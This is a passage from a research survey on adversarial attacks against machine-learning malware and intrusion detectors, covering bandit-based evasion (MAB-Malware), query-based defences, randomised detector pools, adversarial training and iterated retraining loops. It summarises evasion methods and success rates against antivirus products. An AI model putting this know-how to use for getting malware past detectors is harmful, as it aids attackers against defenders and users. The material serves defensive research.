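In simulations by Bose and colleagues, the perturbed-leader method was also slow to respond when a new kind of attacker appeared. They compared it with their own method, which estimates who is attacking and plans several moves ahead. In a network simulation with an attacker who always chose the most damaging attack, their method earned 26% more than either the perturbed-leader method or uniformly random switching, so the perturbed-leader method did no better on average than choosing at random. The size of this percentage means little,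 because they add an arbitrary 200 points to the reward in every round. In a web application simulation with a similar attacker, random switching did much worse than the learning methods. In another, where a new kind of attacker dominated for about a third of the rounds, the disadvantage of random switching grew when switching costs had more weight.

### Reacting to suspicious queries

An attacker who refines an evasion step by step usually sends many similar queries. Stateful defences store earlier queries and look for these similarities. Early versions grouped queries by account or network address, but an attacker can use several accounts and addresses. Blacklight, a later defence, compares compressed fingerprints of queries regardless of who sent them.

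An attacker can observe which queries such a defence rejects and learn roughly how similar it allows queries to be. An attack called OARS used this information to get past Blacklight. A stricter defence would make this harder, but would also reject more harmless users who happen to send similar inputs.

In *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023, later revised), Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues trained both the attacker and the detector with reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward over a whole sequence of actions. Unlike a plain bandit, this attacker can make a query now because it will help later.

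The researchers studied attacks on image classifiers in which the attacker sees only the predicted label. The attacker starts with an image that the model already assigns to the class the attacker wants, and gradually makes it resemble the original while keeping the wrong label. The attacker tries to minimise the visible change within a limited number of queries, and uses reinforcement learning to tune this search jointly with its methods of disguising related queries. The defender also uses reinforcement learning, to tune an active defence that can reject queries or give misleading answers. The researchers first trained each side separately and then both together, as opponents in a zero-sum game.

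The learning attacker got past Blacklight even without the rejection signal that OARS needs. The researchers' own active defence fully withstood OARS, but they found that learning attackers could get past active defences too, so the defences also had to adapt. They conclude that active defences are necessary, because a deployed model can't change its own decisions in response to an attack, but insufficient on their own.

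Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that only a test against an optimal attacker can show that a defence is trustworthy. Reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to produce an optimal attacker, so a trained attacker's score, like a bandit attacker's, is only a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve. It is also uncertain how well the results apply to malware. An image can change by tiny amounts, while a program either has a feature or doesn't, so each query in a malware attack may be more informative.

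### Does randomising make a detector safe?

Randomising fails when the models share a weak point. In the game with three models and three attacks, suppose the attacker finds a fourth attack that gets past models 1 and 2, or past all three models. The table gives the success rate of the best attack for different probabilities of using each model.

| Probabilities of models 1, 2 and 3 | Three original attacks | With an attack that gets past 1 and 2 | With an attack that gets past all three |
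|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Against the attack that gets past models 1 and 2, the two count as a single model, so the defender should use model 3 half of the time. The exploitability is then 0.17 for equal probabilities and 0.4 for the badly weighted mixture in the second row. No choice of probabilities helps against the attack that all three models miss. Rashid and Such therefore recommend pools that combine different families of models, such as random forests and neural networks, rather than only neural networks.

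A good mixture can also fail if the attacker can easily make many attempts and needs only one success. If each independent try has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, after ten tries and 90% after 22. Randomising can even help this attacker, because repeating a failed attack is pointless against a fixed detector but gets a new draw from a random one. The defender could avoid this by drawing once per account and keeping the result, although an attacker with many accounts would still get many draws.

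If the defender can run every model on every input, flagging an input when any model flags it is safer than picking one model at random. An attack that gets past three models out of ten succeeds 30% of the time against a uniform random draw, but never against all ten together. However, the combination can raise more false alarms: if each model flags 0.5% of harmless files, a random draw also flags 0.5%, but the combination could flag as many as 5%. Rashid and Such tested this kind of combination, which they call veto voting. It held up well against most attacks, and attacks developed on trained copies of it never got past it on the SLEIPNIR dataset, but its false alarm rate was much higher than that of most other defences.

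Randomising therefore makes most sense when false alarms or computing time rule out combining the models, and when the attacker loses something with each failure. If every blocked attempt loses the attacker an account, an attacker with a 10% success rate loses nine accounts on average before the first success. Randomising is also useful when an attacker has to get past the detector repeatedly. An evasion that works once against a fixed detector will keep working, but one that works 53% of the time, the average for StratDef on SLEIPNIR, has about a 4% chance of working five times in a row if the draws are independent.

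## From successful evasions to training cases

Changing the detector at random does not remove weaknesses that all its versions share. To remove them, a defender can train on attacks that exploit them, which a bandit attacker produces as a by-product of testing. The attacker's raw output is unsuitable for training because some altered files no longer work, many are near-copies of one another, and the detector has classified all of them as harmless. A mined case is an evasion found by a simulated attacker that the defender has confirmed is a real attack and labelled for training.

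### How MAB-Malware assigns credit

MAB-Malware, the bandit attacker that Song and colleagues built in 2020, alters malicious Windows programs until a detector stops flagging them. Each arm is a change paired with the content it uses, because whether a change works can depend on that content. The attacker chooses arms by Thompson sampling, and each arm starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior.

The attacker applies several changes to the same file, one after another, so a file that evades the detector may contain changes that contributed nothing. Crediting all of them would distort the learner's estimates of which changes work. MAB-Malware therefore adds a minimising step after each evasion, in which it removes one change at a time and resubmits the file. If the file still evades the detector, the program leaves that change out. If the detector flags the file, the change was necessary, and the program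 tries to replace it with a smaller one. The program records a success only for the changes that remain.

Suppose an attacker applies changes A, B and C in turn, and the file gets through only after C. Under the researchers' pseudocode, A and B each get a failure because the detector still flags the file after them. The minimiser then finds that the file gets through without A, but not without B or C, so only B and C get a success. The distributions become Beta(1, 2) for A, Beta(2, 2) for B and Beta(2, 1) for C, with means of 0.33, 0.5 and 0.67. Without the minimiser, A would have the same mean as B, 0.5, and look just as useful.

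Some arms start with random content. When one of these contributes to an evasion, the program creates a new arm that pairs the change with the content that worked. The new arm starts at Beta(1, 1), so the attacker will probably try it soon. For example, an older arm with 2 successes in 18 tries has the distribution Beta(3, 17), and the new arm has an 85% chance of getting the higher draw.

The minimiser can still misassign credit. If A and B are interchangeable, it removes whichever it tests first and credits the other. It also needs many extra submissions, which the pseudocode doesn't count towards the attacker's limit, so a real attacker who minimised every evasion would need more submissions than the stated limit. Spencer and Sun (2021), in *Dissecting Malware in the Wild*, found minimisation so slow that they could test MAB-Malware on only 100 of their roughly 2,500 files, even with high-performance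 computers.

The minimised file is often more useful to the defender than the original evasion because it points to the cause. Song and colleagues tested three commercial antivirus products, and changing a single byte was enough to evade one of them with 33 files and another with 32. That suggests a rule that matches known files too exactly. The defender would have to broaden such a rule, since retraining a statistical model wouldn't repair it.

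### Evasion rates in 2020

Song and colleagues started with 5,000 malicious files that showed harmful behaviour when run and that more than 80% of antivirus engines recognised. They attacked the 2019 competition versions of two research detectors. MalConv is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, and EMBER is a set of decision trees that uses 2,350 measured features. Of the files each detector had originally detected, MAB-Malware got 97.72% past MalConv and 74.4% past EMBER. An earlier attack, which evolves successful files by combining and mutating them, achieved 63.6% against MalConv and 50.0% against EMBER.

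The tools in that comparison differed both in the changes they could make and in how they chose among them, so the researchers also tested other ways of choosing among MAB-Malware's own changes. The bandit did much better than random choice, while a search that planned sequences of changes was barely better than random.

The gain was smaller against the commercial products, which the researchers tested on 1,000 files. For two of them, the bandit raised the evasion rate by 8 to 9 percentage points over random choice. For the third, the final rates were almost the same, although the bandit found its evasions sooner. Most evasions of these products therefore came from the set of available changes, and a defender could have found them by choosing changes at random.

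Evasions that worked on one research detector also worked on the other more than 80% of the time, but fewer than 7% transferred between the research detectors and the commercial products. A company that collected training cases by attacking a public research model might therefore get many that its own detector already catches, so it would do better to attack a copy of its own detector.

All these figures describe detectors from before 2021, and current ones may do much better or worse. Researchers still use the method. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) generates altered malware with it, and *REPLICANT* (2026) adapts it to Android and compares a new attacker with it and four other learning attackers, with 20 queries per file.

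### Thompson sampling against UCB1

Song and colleagues preferred Thompson sampling to UCB1 because some commercial products take minutes to return a verdict, and a learner that chooses at random copes better with such delays. Spencer and Sun later compared the two within MAB-Malware and found Thompson sampling almost twice as effective at producing evasions over 4,500 iterations. They used at most 100 files and tested only against MalConv, so the size of the advantage is quite uncertain.

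Spencer and Sun conclude that a learner has to explore rather than only repeat what has worked. But standard UCB1 explores too, and it may have lost because it explored too much. MAB-Malware keeps adding arms, and UCB1 has to try each of them.

### Checking that the attack still works

A file can get past a detector because the attacker's changes broke the file. A broken file can't do any harm, so it isn't a missed attack, and training on it as a malicious example would teach the detector to flag harmless files.

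To measure how often this happens, Song and colleagues took 50 malicious files, applied one change at a time, and ran the originals and the altered files in a sandbox, an isolated computer for observing suspicious programs. With MAB-Malware, 217 of 225 altered files (96%) behaved like the originals, compared with 93 of 253 (37%) with an earlier tool, Gym-Malware. At these rates, 1,000 apparent evasions would include about 964 real attacks with MAB-Malware and 368 with Gym-Malware.

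A complete evasion may break a file more often than a single change does, because it can contain several changes. If each change independently preserves the file's function 96.4% of the time, two changes together preserve it 93% of the time. MAB-Malware therefore runs each minimised evasion and, if the behaviour has changed, puts the original file back in the queue.

Many researchers have used weaker checks. *DroidBreaker* (2026) reviews earlier attacks on Android detectors and finds that some researchers confirmed only that they could repackage the altered app, while most also confirmed that it installed. Neither check runs the app, so an app that crashes on opening would pass both. Even an app that opens normally may have lost its harmful function, so the tester has to compare its behaviour with the original's.

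One run of each version may not be enough for that comparison. *Tarallo* (2025) describes an experiment that ran original and altered malware five times each and found the same function in 89% of cases. Some of the remaining differences may have come from random variation rather than damage. Suppose a malicious program contacts its server in 80% of runs. A single run of an intact copy would miss this behaviour 20% of the time, but five independent runs would all miss it 0.03% of the time.

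For an altered file to count as an evasion, the detector must also have caught the original. If the detector misses 100 of 1,000 malicious files before any attack, and the attacker then gets 450 of the other 900 past it, the evasion rate is 50%. Counting the first 100 as evasions would raise the rate to 55% and credit the attacker with mistakes the detector was already making. *More Is Never Less* (2026), a study of malware detection with monthly retraining, counts only files that the detector flagged before the attacker altered them, as Song and colleagues do. Files that the detector missed from the start can still be useful training data, but they are not evidence of what the attacker learned.

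A file that evades one component of an antivirus product may still be caught by another. Song and colleagues altered 30 ransomware files so that they passed the checks that three antivirus products make before a program runs. Two of the products blocked the files once they ran. The third product's behaviour monitoring missed all 30, but its online version detected them. A defender can use all 30 as training cases for the first check, but shouldn't count them all as failures of the whole product.

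### Labels, duplicates and harmless counterparts

Every evasion is a file that the detector classified as harmless, so an automated system that takes its training labels from the detector's own verdicts will mislabel all of them. Košťál and Jureček (2026) found in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* that when mislabelled evasions made up only 0.5% of the training data, the evasion rate against the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. Song and colleagues didn't upload their altered files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, because many of the companies behind those products use the uploads for retraining and the altered files could have corrupted their models.

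A bandit attacker also produces many near-duplicates, because it repeats whatever works. Suppose 800 of 1,000 evasions rely on the same arm. A defender who trains on all of them gives that weakness four times the weight of all the others combined. The minimiser helps the defender find duplicates by grouping evasions according to the changes that remain, then keeping a limited number from each group.

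Duplicates also distort the test. If the defender randomly sets aside 200 of those 1,000 evasions for testing, about 160 of them will rely on the dominant arm. A detector that has learned to recognise only that arm's content would catch about 80% of the test cases. It is safer to divide the original files before mining and run a separate attacker on each part, so that versions of the same program can't end up on both sides. The two attackers may still discover the same trick, so a harder test needs a held-out attacker with different arms.

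The training data also need harmless files that resemble the mined cases. Suppose every mined case has a trait that 2% of harmless files share. If the training data contain 1,000 mined cases and hardly any harmless files with this trait, the detector may learn to flag the trait, which could cause up to 200 false alarms per 10,000 harmless files. The defender can collect more harmless files that have the trait naturally, or make the attacker's changes to harmless files and label the results harmless. The defender can also remove the trait from the detector's inputs, but Song and colleagues warn that completely ignoring easily altered features can reduce accuracy.

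### Retuning or retraining

Retuning adjusts a detector's threshold or weights, while retraining refits the model on data that include the mined cases. Lowering the threshold is quick and easy to reverse, but it also flags every harmless event whose score lies between the old threshold and the new one. Retraining may raise the scores of the mined cases without raising those of harmless events.

This table illustrates the trade-off with invented figures for a day that has 10,000 harmless events and 100 attacks, 10 of which use an evasion that the bandit found.

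| Detector | Ordinary attacks caught, of 90 | Evasive attacks caught, of 10 | False alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 | 0 | 1% | 100 | 45% |
| Lower threshold | 86 | 6 | 4% | 400 | 19% |
| Retrained | 80 | 7 | 1% | 100 | 47% |

Lowering the threshold catches 11 more attacks but adds 300 false alarms, or about 27 for each extra attack. This is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than 27 times as much harm as a false alarm. If an analyst needs ten minutes per alarm, the daily workload rises from 30 hours to 82. A team that can't handle this would have to leave alarms unread and might stop fewer attacks than before.

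The retrained detector in the table catches fewer attacks, evasive and ordinary combined, than the one with the lower threshold, but most security teams would probably prefer it. It also misses one ordinary attack that the original caught, which can easily happen when a model has to fit new cases. Retraining does not always keep false alarms this low. In Xu and colleagues' website detector, it multiplied them by about 20.

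Retraining usually shifts the scores of harmless events too, so the defender has to choose the threshold again before comparing detectors. This requires many harmless events that were not used in training. With 1,000 events, the standard error of a 1% false alarm rate is about 0.3 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about 0.1.

### Strong attacks at once or step by step

An adversarial curriculum is a sequence of training cases drawn from attackers that respond to the detector as it improves. The defender has to decide how difficult the cases should be at each stage. Much of the research on this question concerns image recognition, where an attacker slightly changes an image's pixels to make a model misclassify it.

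The simplest approach uses the strongest available attack from the start. It tries to solve

min over θ of the average of [max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

where x is a training image, y is its correct label, δ is a change within the permitted size, and L measures the error of the model f with parameters θ. For each image, the attack searches for the change that causes the largest error. The trainer then adjusts θ to reduce the error on the altered images, and the search begins again. The usual search takes k small steps, each in the direction that increases the error fastest, so a larger k generally means a stronger attack.

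In *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018), Cai, Du and colleagues suspected that starting with strong attacks made the model overfit, learning its training cases too closely to do well on new ones. They began with unaltered images and increased the attack strength, k, by one whenever accuracy hadn't improved for ten passes through the training data. With two further techniques, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, from 46.18% to 69.27%. They counted an image as correct only if every attack they tried on it failed.

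The two further techniques were essential. One mixes weaker attacks from earlier stages into each batch of training images. The other rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels before the image reaches the model. The table gives the accuracy of one of the two networks with different combinations of techniques.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest attack at once | 46.18% | 47.04% |
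| Gradually stronger attacks | 41.40% | 61.25% |
| All strengths mixed, in no order | 33.82% | 35.33% |
| Gradually stronger, with earlier attacks mixed in | 1.20% | 69.27% |

Training on gradually stronger attacks did worse than training on the strongest attack from the start, except when rounding was added, which put it 14 points ahead. The network that scored 1.20% was right 73% of the time against attacks of up to seven steps, the strongest in its training, so it had learned to resist those attacks but almost nothing stronger.

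Mixing addresses a different problem, which Cai and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting. They trained a network on gradually stronger attacks using SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. After the stage with seven-step attacks, the network was almost 100% accurate against six-step attacks. Two stages later, its accuracy against them had fallen below 10%. A defender who trains only on the latest mined cases could have the same problem, so it seems sensible to keep a sample of the old ones when repeating the attack and retraining.

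Later results cast doubt on the size of Cai and colleagues' gain. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, cite another group's test where the method achieved only 46.06% against a 20-step attack and 42.28% against an attack by Carlini and Wagner. That group used a different network and may have implemented the method differently, but the gap is large enough that the original 69.27% shouldn't count as strong evidence for gradual training.

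Zhang and colleagues' own method, friendly adversarial training, needs no schedule. It stops altering an image as soon as the model misclassifies it, or a few steps later. Early in training, one or two steps may be enough. As the model becomes harder to fool, the search needs more steps, so the cases become more difficult automatically. The researchers argue that the strongest attacks push images in among those of another class, so the model has to fit contradictory examples.

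| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | 20-step attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest attack at once | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Cai and colleagues' curriculum | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Friendly, changes up to 8/255 per pixel | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, changes up to 16/255 per pixel | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

With the usual limit of 8/255, friendly training gained two points on unaltered images and almost nothing against attacks. With twice that limit, it gained four points against the 20-step attack and two against the other, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed about the same. Training on the strongest attack throughout might not have benefited from the larger limit, because in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a smaller network, that method's accuracy under attack fell sharply beyond roughly this point. The first two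 rows come from the other group's paper, so the comparison is less controlled than a single experiment would be.

MAB-Malware's minimised evasions resemble friendly cases, because they contain little more than the changes needed to get past the detector. They may therefore suit the early stages of training. A detector trained only on these might still miss heavily altered files, so the defender should probably also keep some evasions unminimised.

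### Letting a bandit choose the training attack

When there are many types of attack, the trainer also has to decide which type to use at each step. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives this choice to a bandit. Its arms are 21 ways of altering images, including fog, blur, compression and three attacks that limit the total change to the pixels. The bandit is on the defender's side here, and is rewarded when training on an attack makes the model more robust. The attack that succeeds most often isn't necessarily the best one to train on, because the model may be unable to learn from it or may become worse at resisting others.

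The reward R has two parts. The first is how quickly the model's error on that type of attack has been falling in recent steps. The second estimates the effect on the other types. If the trainer used blur three times and snow once between two uses of fog, R attributes three quarters of any improvement or deterioration on fog to blur. The estimate is crude, since snow might have caused the whole change, but measuring the effect directly would require running every attack at every step.

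The bandit then gives attack type v the score

exp(10Rᵥ) + √(2 ln N / Nᵥ)

where Nᵥ is the number of times the trainer has used that type and N is the total for all types. The second term is the same as in UCB1. Unlike UCB1, the bandit doesn't always pick the highest score, but draws a type at random with probabilities proportional to the scores and to weights that the researchers set for each type's importance. Suppose two equally important types have each had 10 of 210 steps, and their rewards are 0.05 and 0. Their scores are 2.68 and 2.03, so the trainer is only about 1.3 times as likely to choose the first.

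Wang and colleagues started with networks that already had some resistance to one type of attack, and trained them for ten more passes through the data. The table gives weighted average accuracy under all 21 attack types, over five runs. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes instead of ten. The last method, PCGrad, runs all 21 attacks at every step and adjusts conflicting updates.

| Choice of attack type | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Average training time |
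|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 33.51% | 16.61% | 40.20% | – |
| Fixed order | 51.23% | 27.12% | 53.03% | 2,375 s |
| Random | 51.41% | 27.53% | 55.91% | 2,387 s |
| Bandit | 51.79% | 27.99% | 57.76% | 2,408 s |
| All types at every step | 52.07% | 28.14% | 57.58% | 47,824 s |

Further training helped a lot, but how the trainer chose the attacks mattered much less. On CIFAR-10, the bandit beat random choice by 0.38 points, or about 1.6 standard errors, which could be luck. On SVHN, it beat random choice by 1.85 points, more than four standard errors, so it probably did help there. Its clearest advantage was over PCGrad, which took nearly 20 times as long to reach similar accuracy.

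The bandit didn't improve every kind of robustness. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues gave the three pixel-limited attacks six times the weight of the others, but the bandit's average against those three was 52.91%, compared with 53.81% for random choice and 53.95% for the fixed order. It made up for this on the other 18 attack types. The exact use of the reward seems to matter little, since the overall average stayed between 51.50% and 51.79% when the researchers replaced the 10 in the score with values from 1 to 20.

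Training on one type of attack can undo progress on another, which may explain why a fixed order did worst on all three datasets. In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a network on one type after another for three passes each, and the changes in accuracy across all the types added up to a net loss. Training against a pixel-limited attack made the network more resistant to most of the other types, but training on most of the others made it less resistant to pixel-limited attacks.

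It is an open question whether a bandit would choose training attacks well for a malware detector. Generating an altered image takes a fraction of a second, but an altered program also has to run in a sandbox before it can become a mined case. Using one type of attack per step instead of all of them could therefore save even more time than it did with images, provided the rewards don't become too noisy to guide the choice.

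## Repeating the attack and the retraining

Retraining a detector on mined cases fixes the weaknesses that the attacker used, but the attacker can then look for others. Suppose three changes to a file get past a detector 90%, 60% and 50% of the time, and a bandit attacker uses the first almost exclusively. After retraining on the attacker's evasions, the detector may block the first change completely and still miss 60% of the files altered with the second. The defender has to attack the retrained detector to find this out.

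### The two-level objective and the loop

Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, write the defender's problem as one optimisation inside another:

min over θ of the average of L(f_θ(x + δ*(θ)), y)

where δ*(θ) is the change δ in S(x) that maximises L_atk(f_θ(x + δ), y).

The notation is the same as for image recognition, except that x is now a file, S(x) is the set of changes that leave the program working as before, and L_atk is largest when the detector classifies a malicious file as harmless. The inner problem is to find the attacker's best response to a fixed detector, and the outer problem is to find the detector with the smallest error when the attacker responds this way.

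Retraining once solves an easier problem. It minimises the error on δ*(θ₀), the best response to the old detector, and treats those evasions as fixed while θ changes. Solving the full problem exactly would require a new attack on every file after each small change to θ, which is impractical for malware. Jurečková and colleagues approximate it with a loop:

1. Train a detector on the original malicious and harmless files.
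2. Attack the current detector, starting from the original malicious training files.
3. Label the successful evasions as malicious and add them to those from all earlier rounds.
4. Refit the detector on the original files and the whole collection of evasions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack finds nothing new or the loop reaches a preset number of rounds.

They then run the attack again on test files that played no part in the loop.

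### Three malware families

Jurečková and colleagues ran this loop with MAB-Malware. They used a separate random forest detector, based on the EMBER features, for each of three malware families. They chose these families because most of their files had already evaded an EMBER detector when modified by MAB-Malware (93% for Mokes, 73% for Strab and 98% for DCRat).

The table gives the evasion rates on the test files, with the average number of queries per successful evasion in brackets.

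| Family | No defence | After one retraining | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% (16) | 6.25% (932) | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% (31) | 45.28% (80) | 1.89% (3,118) |
| DCRat | 96% (16) | 90% (60) | 0% |

Retraining once nearly stopped the attacks for Mokes, roughly halved them for Strab and barely affected them for DCRat. The number of new evasions in each round of attack and retraining also differed between families.

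| Family | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 130 | 139 | 5 | 4 | – | 278 |
| Strab | 128 | 118 | 25 | 99 | 1 | 371 |
| DCRat | 155 | 155 | 155 | – | – | 465 |

The loop stops when the attack finds nothing new, so a round without evasions presumably followed the last one listed for each family. DCRat's attacker succeeded equally often in three consecutive rounds and then failed completely, so a defender who stopped after two rounds would have concluded that retraining didn't work. The attacker may have exploited a different weakness in each round, but the study doesn't report which changes the evasions relied on.

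Strab shows the opposite danger, that retraining can appear to have converged when it hasn't. The number of new evasions fell to 25 in the third round, but the attacker got past the next refitted detector 99 times. Refitting a random forest can move its decision boundaries anywhere, so it may open one gap while closing another.

The Mokes results are hard to reconcile. After one retraining, the attack succeeded on 6.25% of the test files, yet the second round produced 139 evasions from the training files. At most 202 malicious files were available for training, so the attack succeeded on at least 69% of them, assuming one evasion per file. The training files should, if anything, be harder to disguise, because the detector has already learned from altered versions of them. Jurečková and colleagues don't explain the difference.

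### About 50 malicious files per test

Each family had 250 malicious and 250 harmless files. Judging from the percentages, the tests used 48 malicious files for Mokes, 53 for Strab and 50 for DCRat. Strab's final evasion rate of 1.89% therefore corresponds to a single file, which took the attacker 3,118 queries. This one file is the basis for the claim that the loop raised the number of queries needed for evasion by two orders of magnitude.

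Small tests are enough to detect large differences. Compared with a single retraining, the loop reduced the number of evasions from 24 to 1 for Strab and from 45 to 0 for DCRat, and luck can't plausibly explain either result. The drop for Mokes, from 3 to 0, could be luck. If the two detectors were equally good, three evasions would all fall on the once-retrained detector about one time in eight.

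Even if none of 50 files evades the detector, the true evasion rate could be as high as about 6% at the 95% confidence level, or about 9% if one of 53 does. These limits assume that the files' outcomes are independent, but files from one family tend to resemble each other.

The tests are much too small to measure the false alarm rate. With about 50 harmless files, a detector with a 1% rate would raise no false alarms 60% of the time. The loop could easily have increased the rate, because it adds only malicious examples. By the end, DCRat's training data contained 465 evasions and at least 155 original malicious files, but no more than 200 harmless ones. None of the harmless files had the attacker's changes, so the detector may have learned to flag the changes themselves.

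Jurečková and colleagues also report no sandbox test of the evasions, so some of them could be broken programs rather than mined cases.

### Did the loop reach an equilibrium?

Jurečková and colleagues conclude from the low and stable evasion rates that the loop reached an ε-Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain more than a small amount ε by changing only its own strategy. They describe the final detectors for Mokes and DCRat as having zero exploitability.

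The evidence covers only one attacker, MAB-Malware, with its particular arms and budget of attempts. The researchers describe their attacker as having full access to the detector, but MAB-Malware learns only from the detector's verdicts. An attacker that read the forest's rules, as the simulated attacker did in Xu and colleagues' website study, could choose its changes much more precisely.

An equilibrium also requires that no other detector would serve the defender better, which the study doesn't test. For Strab, it describes 1.89% as the greatest robustness achievable with these features and a random forest, but a forest that flagged every file would have an evasion rate of 0%. The claim could be true only if false alarms counted against the detector, and supporting it would require comparing this detector with many others at the same false alarm rate.

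Another problem is that a loop returning a single fixed detector can reach an equilibrium only if that detector is good enough on its own. In the three-channel game, for example, a guard who commits to one channel always loses, and the equilibrium exists only because the guard can randomise.

### Cycling and forgetting

A loop that trains only on the latest evasions may keep returning to earlier detectors without improving. Suppose that three detectors and three kinds of attack are matched as in rock-paper-scissors. Each detector stops the attack it specialises in, misses another, and stops the third half of the time.

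| Detector | Attack A gets through | Attack B gets through | Attack C gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised in A | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Specialised in B | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Specialised in C | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The defender starts with the detector specialised in A, and the attacker responds with B. Retraining on B alone gives the detector specialised in B, so the attacker switches to C. The defender retrains on C, the attacker returns to A, and retraining on A restores the original detector. Every new attack gets through 100% of the time, however long the loop continues.

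The cycle depends on retrained detectors forgetting how to block earlier attacks. The original detector always blocks A, its replacement blocks A half the time, and the one after that never blocks it. Cai and colleagues saw the same forgetting in image recognition.

Keeping all past evasions can break the cycle. Suppose a fourth detector blocks all three attacks. If the defender trains on B alone, it has no reason to prefer this detector to the one specialised in B, because neither makes errors on B. Once the collection contains both A and B, only the fourth detector makes no errors, so the defender chooses it and none of the three attacks succeeds. The method therefore works if the model is flexible enough to block everything in the collection at an acceptable false alarm rate.

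Without the fourth detector, a complete collection doesn't help. If it contains equal numbers of A, B and C, each specialised detector misses half of the cases, and some attack always gets through whichever detector the defender picks. The best defence is then to draw a detector at random with equal probability, which limits every attack to a 50% success rate.

A defender can check for forgetting by storing the detector and the batch of evasions from each round, then running every detector on every batch. If later detectors miss an old batch that earlier ones had learned to catch, retraining has caused forgetting. If only new attacks succeed, the detector still catches the old ones but has other weaknesses.

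### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951 to solve games by repeated best responses. Each side responds to the whole history of the other side's choices, not only the latest one. The defender trains on all past attacks in proportion to how often they occurred, and the attacker looks for the attack that would do best on average against all past detectors.

In the game with three specialised detectors, this leads to the same sequence as before if ties go to the earlier letter. The newest detector still always loses to the attack that follows it. But a defender who draws at random from the first 100 detectors holds every attack to a success rate of at most 50.5%, half a percentage point above the minimax value.

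Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this works in any two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. The exploitability of a random draw from all past detectors falls towards zero as the rounds continue. The guarantee doesn't cover the newest detector, which is the one most defenders would use. Convergence can also be very slow. With m detectors and n attacks, the general bound after t rounds shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/(m+n−2)). For three of each, this is t^(−1/4), so reducing the bound to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

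The malware loop resembles fictitious play only on the defender's side. The defender trains on all past evasions, but the attacker responds only to the newest detector, which is also the only one the defender uses. Robinson's theorem therefore doesn't apply. The theorem also assumes that each side finds an exact best response, which a bandit attacker may fail to do.

### The double oracle method

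Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced the double oracle method in 2003. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response, such as a search for attacks or the training of a detector. The method keeps a list of detectors and a list of attacks, and repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the equilibrium of the game that uses only the listed detectors and attacks. This gives each side a mixture of its options.
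2. Find the best attack of any kind against the defender's mixture, and the best detector of any kind against the attacker's mixture.
3. Add these to the lists if they improve on the existing options, and stop if neither does.

The table applies the method to the three specialised detectors. Brackets show what the method adds next.

| Detectors | Attacks | Defender's mixture | Success rate of the best attack | Miss rate of the best detector |
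|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Always A | 100% (B) | 0% |
| A | A, B | Always A | 100% | 0% (B) |
| A, B | A, B | A 1/3, B 2/3 | 83% (C) | 33% |
| A, B | A, B, C | A 2/3, B 1/3 | 67% | 17% (C) |
| A, B, C | A, B, C | 1/3 each | 50% | 50% |

In a finite game, the method always ends at an exact equilibrium, because every round either adds a new strategy or stops. It may have to add every strategy first, as it does here, but in larger games it can stop after adding only a small fraction of them.

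The last two columns also show how much the defender can still improve. The minimax value always lies between them, so with two detectors and two attacks it must be between 33% and 83%. Reporting this gap in the loop would give much better evidence of an equilibrium than reporting a falling number of evasions.

The upper limit is valid only if the search finds the best attack, which a bandit attacker may not. If both searches always came within ε of the best response, the method would stop within ε of equilibrium, but nobody can currently verify that condition for malware. The defender also has to keep several detectors running and choose among them at random, which has drawbacks when attackers can retry.

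### Deciding when to replace a detector

Refitting can make a detector worse, as happened in Strab's fourth round, so a defender needs a rule for accepting a retrained detector. Ioannou, Christophorou and colleagues include such a rule in a loop for detecting network intrusions (*Adaptive active-defense hardening of ML-based NIDS against RL-driven adversaries*, May 2026). Their attackers use reinforcement learning to adjust 39 measured features of malicious traffic in up to ten steps. After each step, the attackers see the detector's exact score, which is more than most real attackers would see.

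The loop retrains the detector on a schedule or after 20,000 evasions. To limit forgetting, it adds harmless traffic to the training data and makes only small adjustments to the model. The new detector replaces the old one only if its F1 score improves and its false alarm rate stays within a set limit. The loop checks this on ordinary validation data and on a separate set of attacks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that the detector catches).

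Ioannou and colleagues report that the attackers drove F1 down to 0 and that retraining restored it to almost 1, but they measured the two scores on different data. They measured the first on traffic the attackers had generated and the second on the ordinary test set, where the detectors had scored at least 0.9995 before any retraining. The second score shows that retraining did little harm to ordinary detection, but not whether it stopped the attackers.

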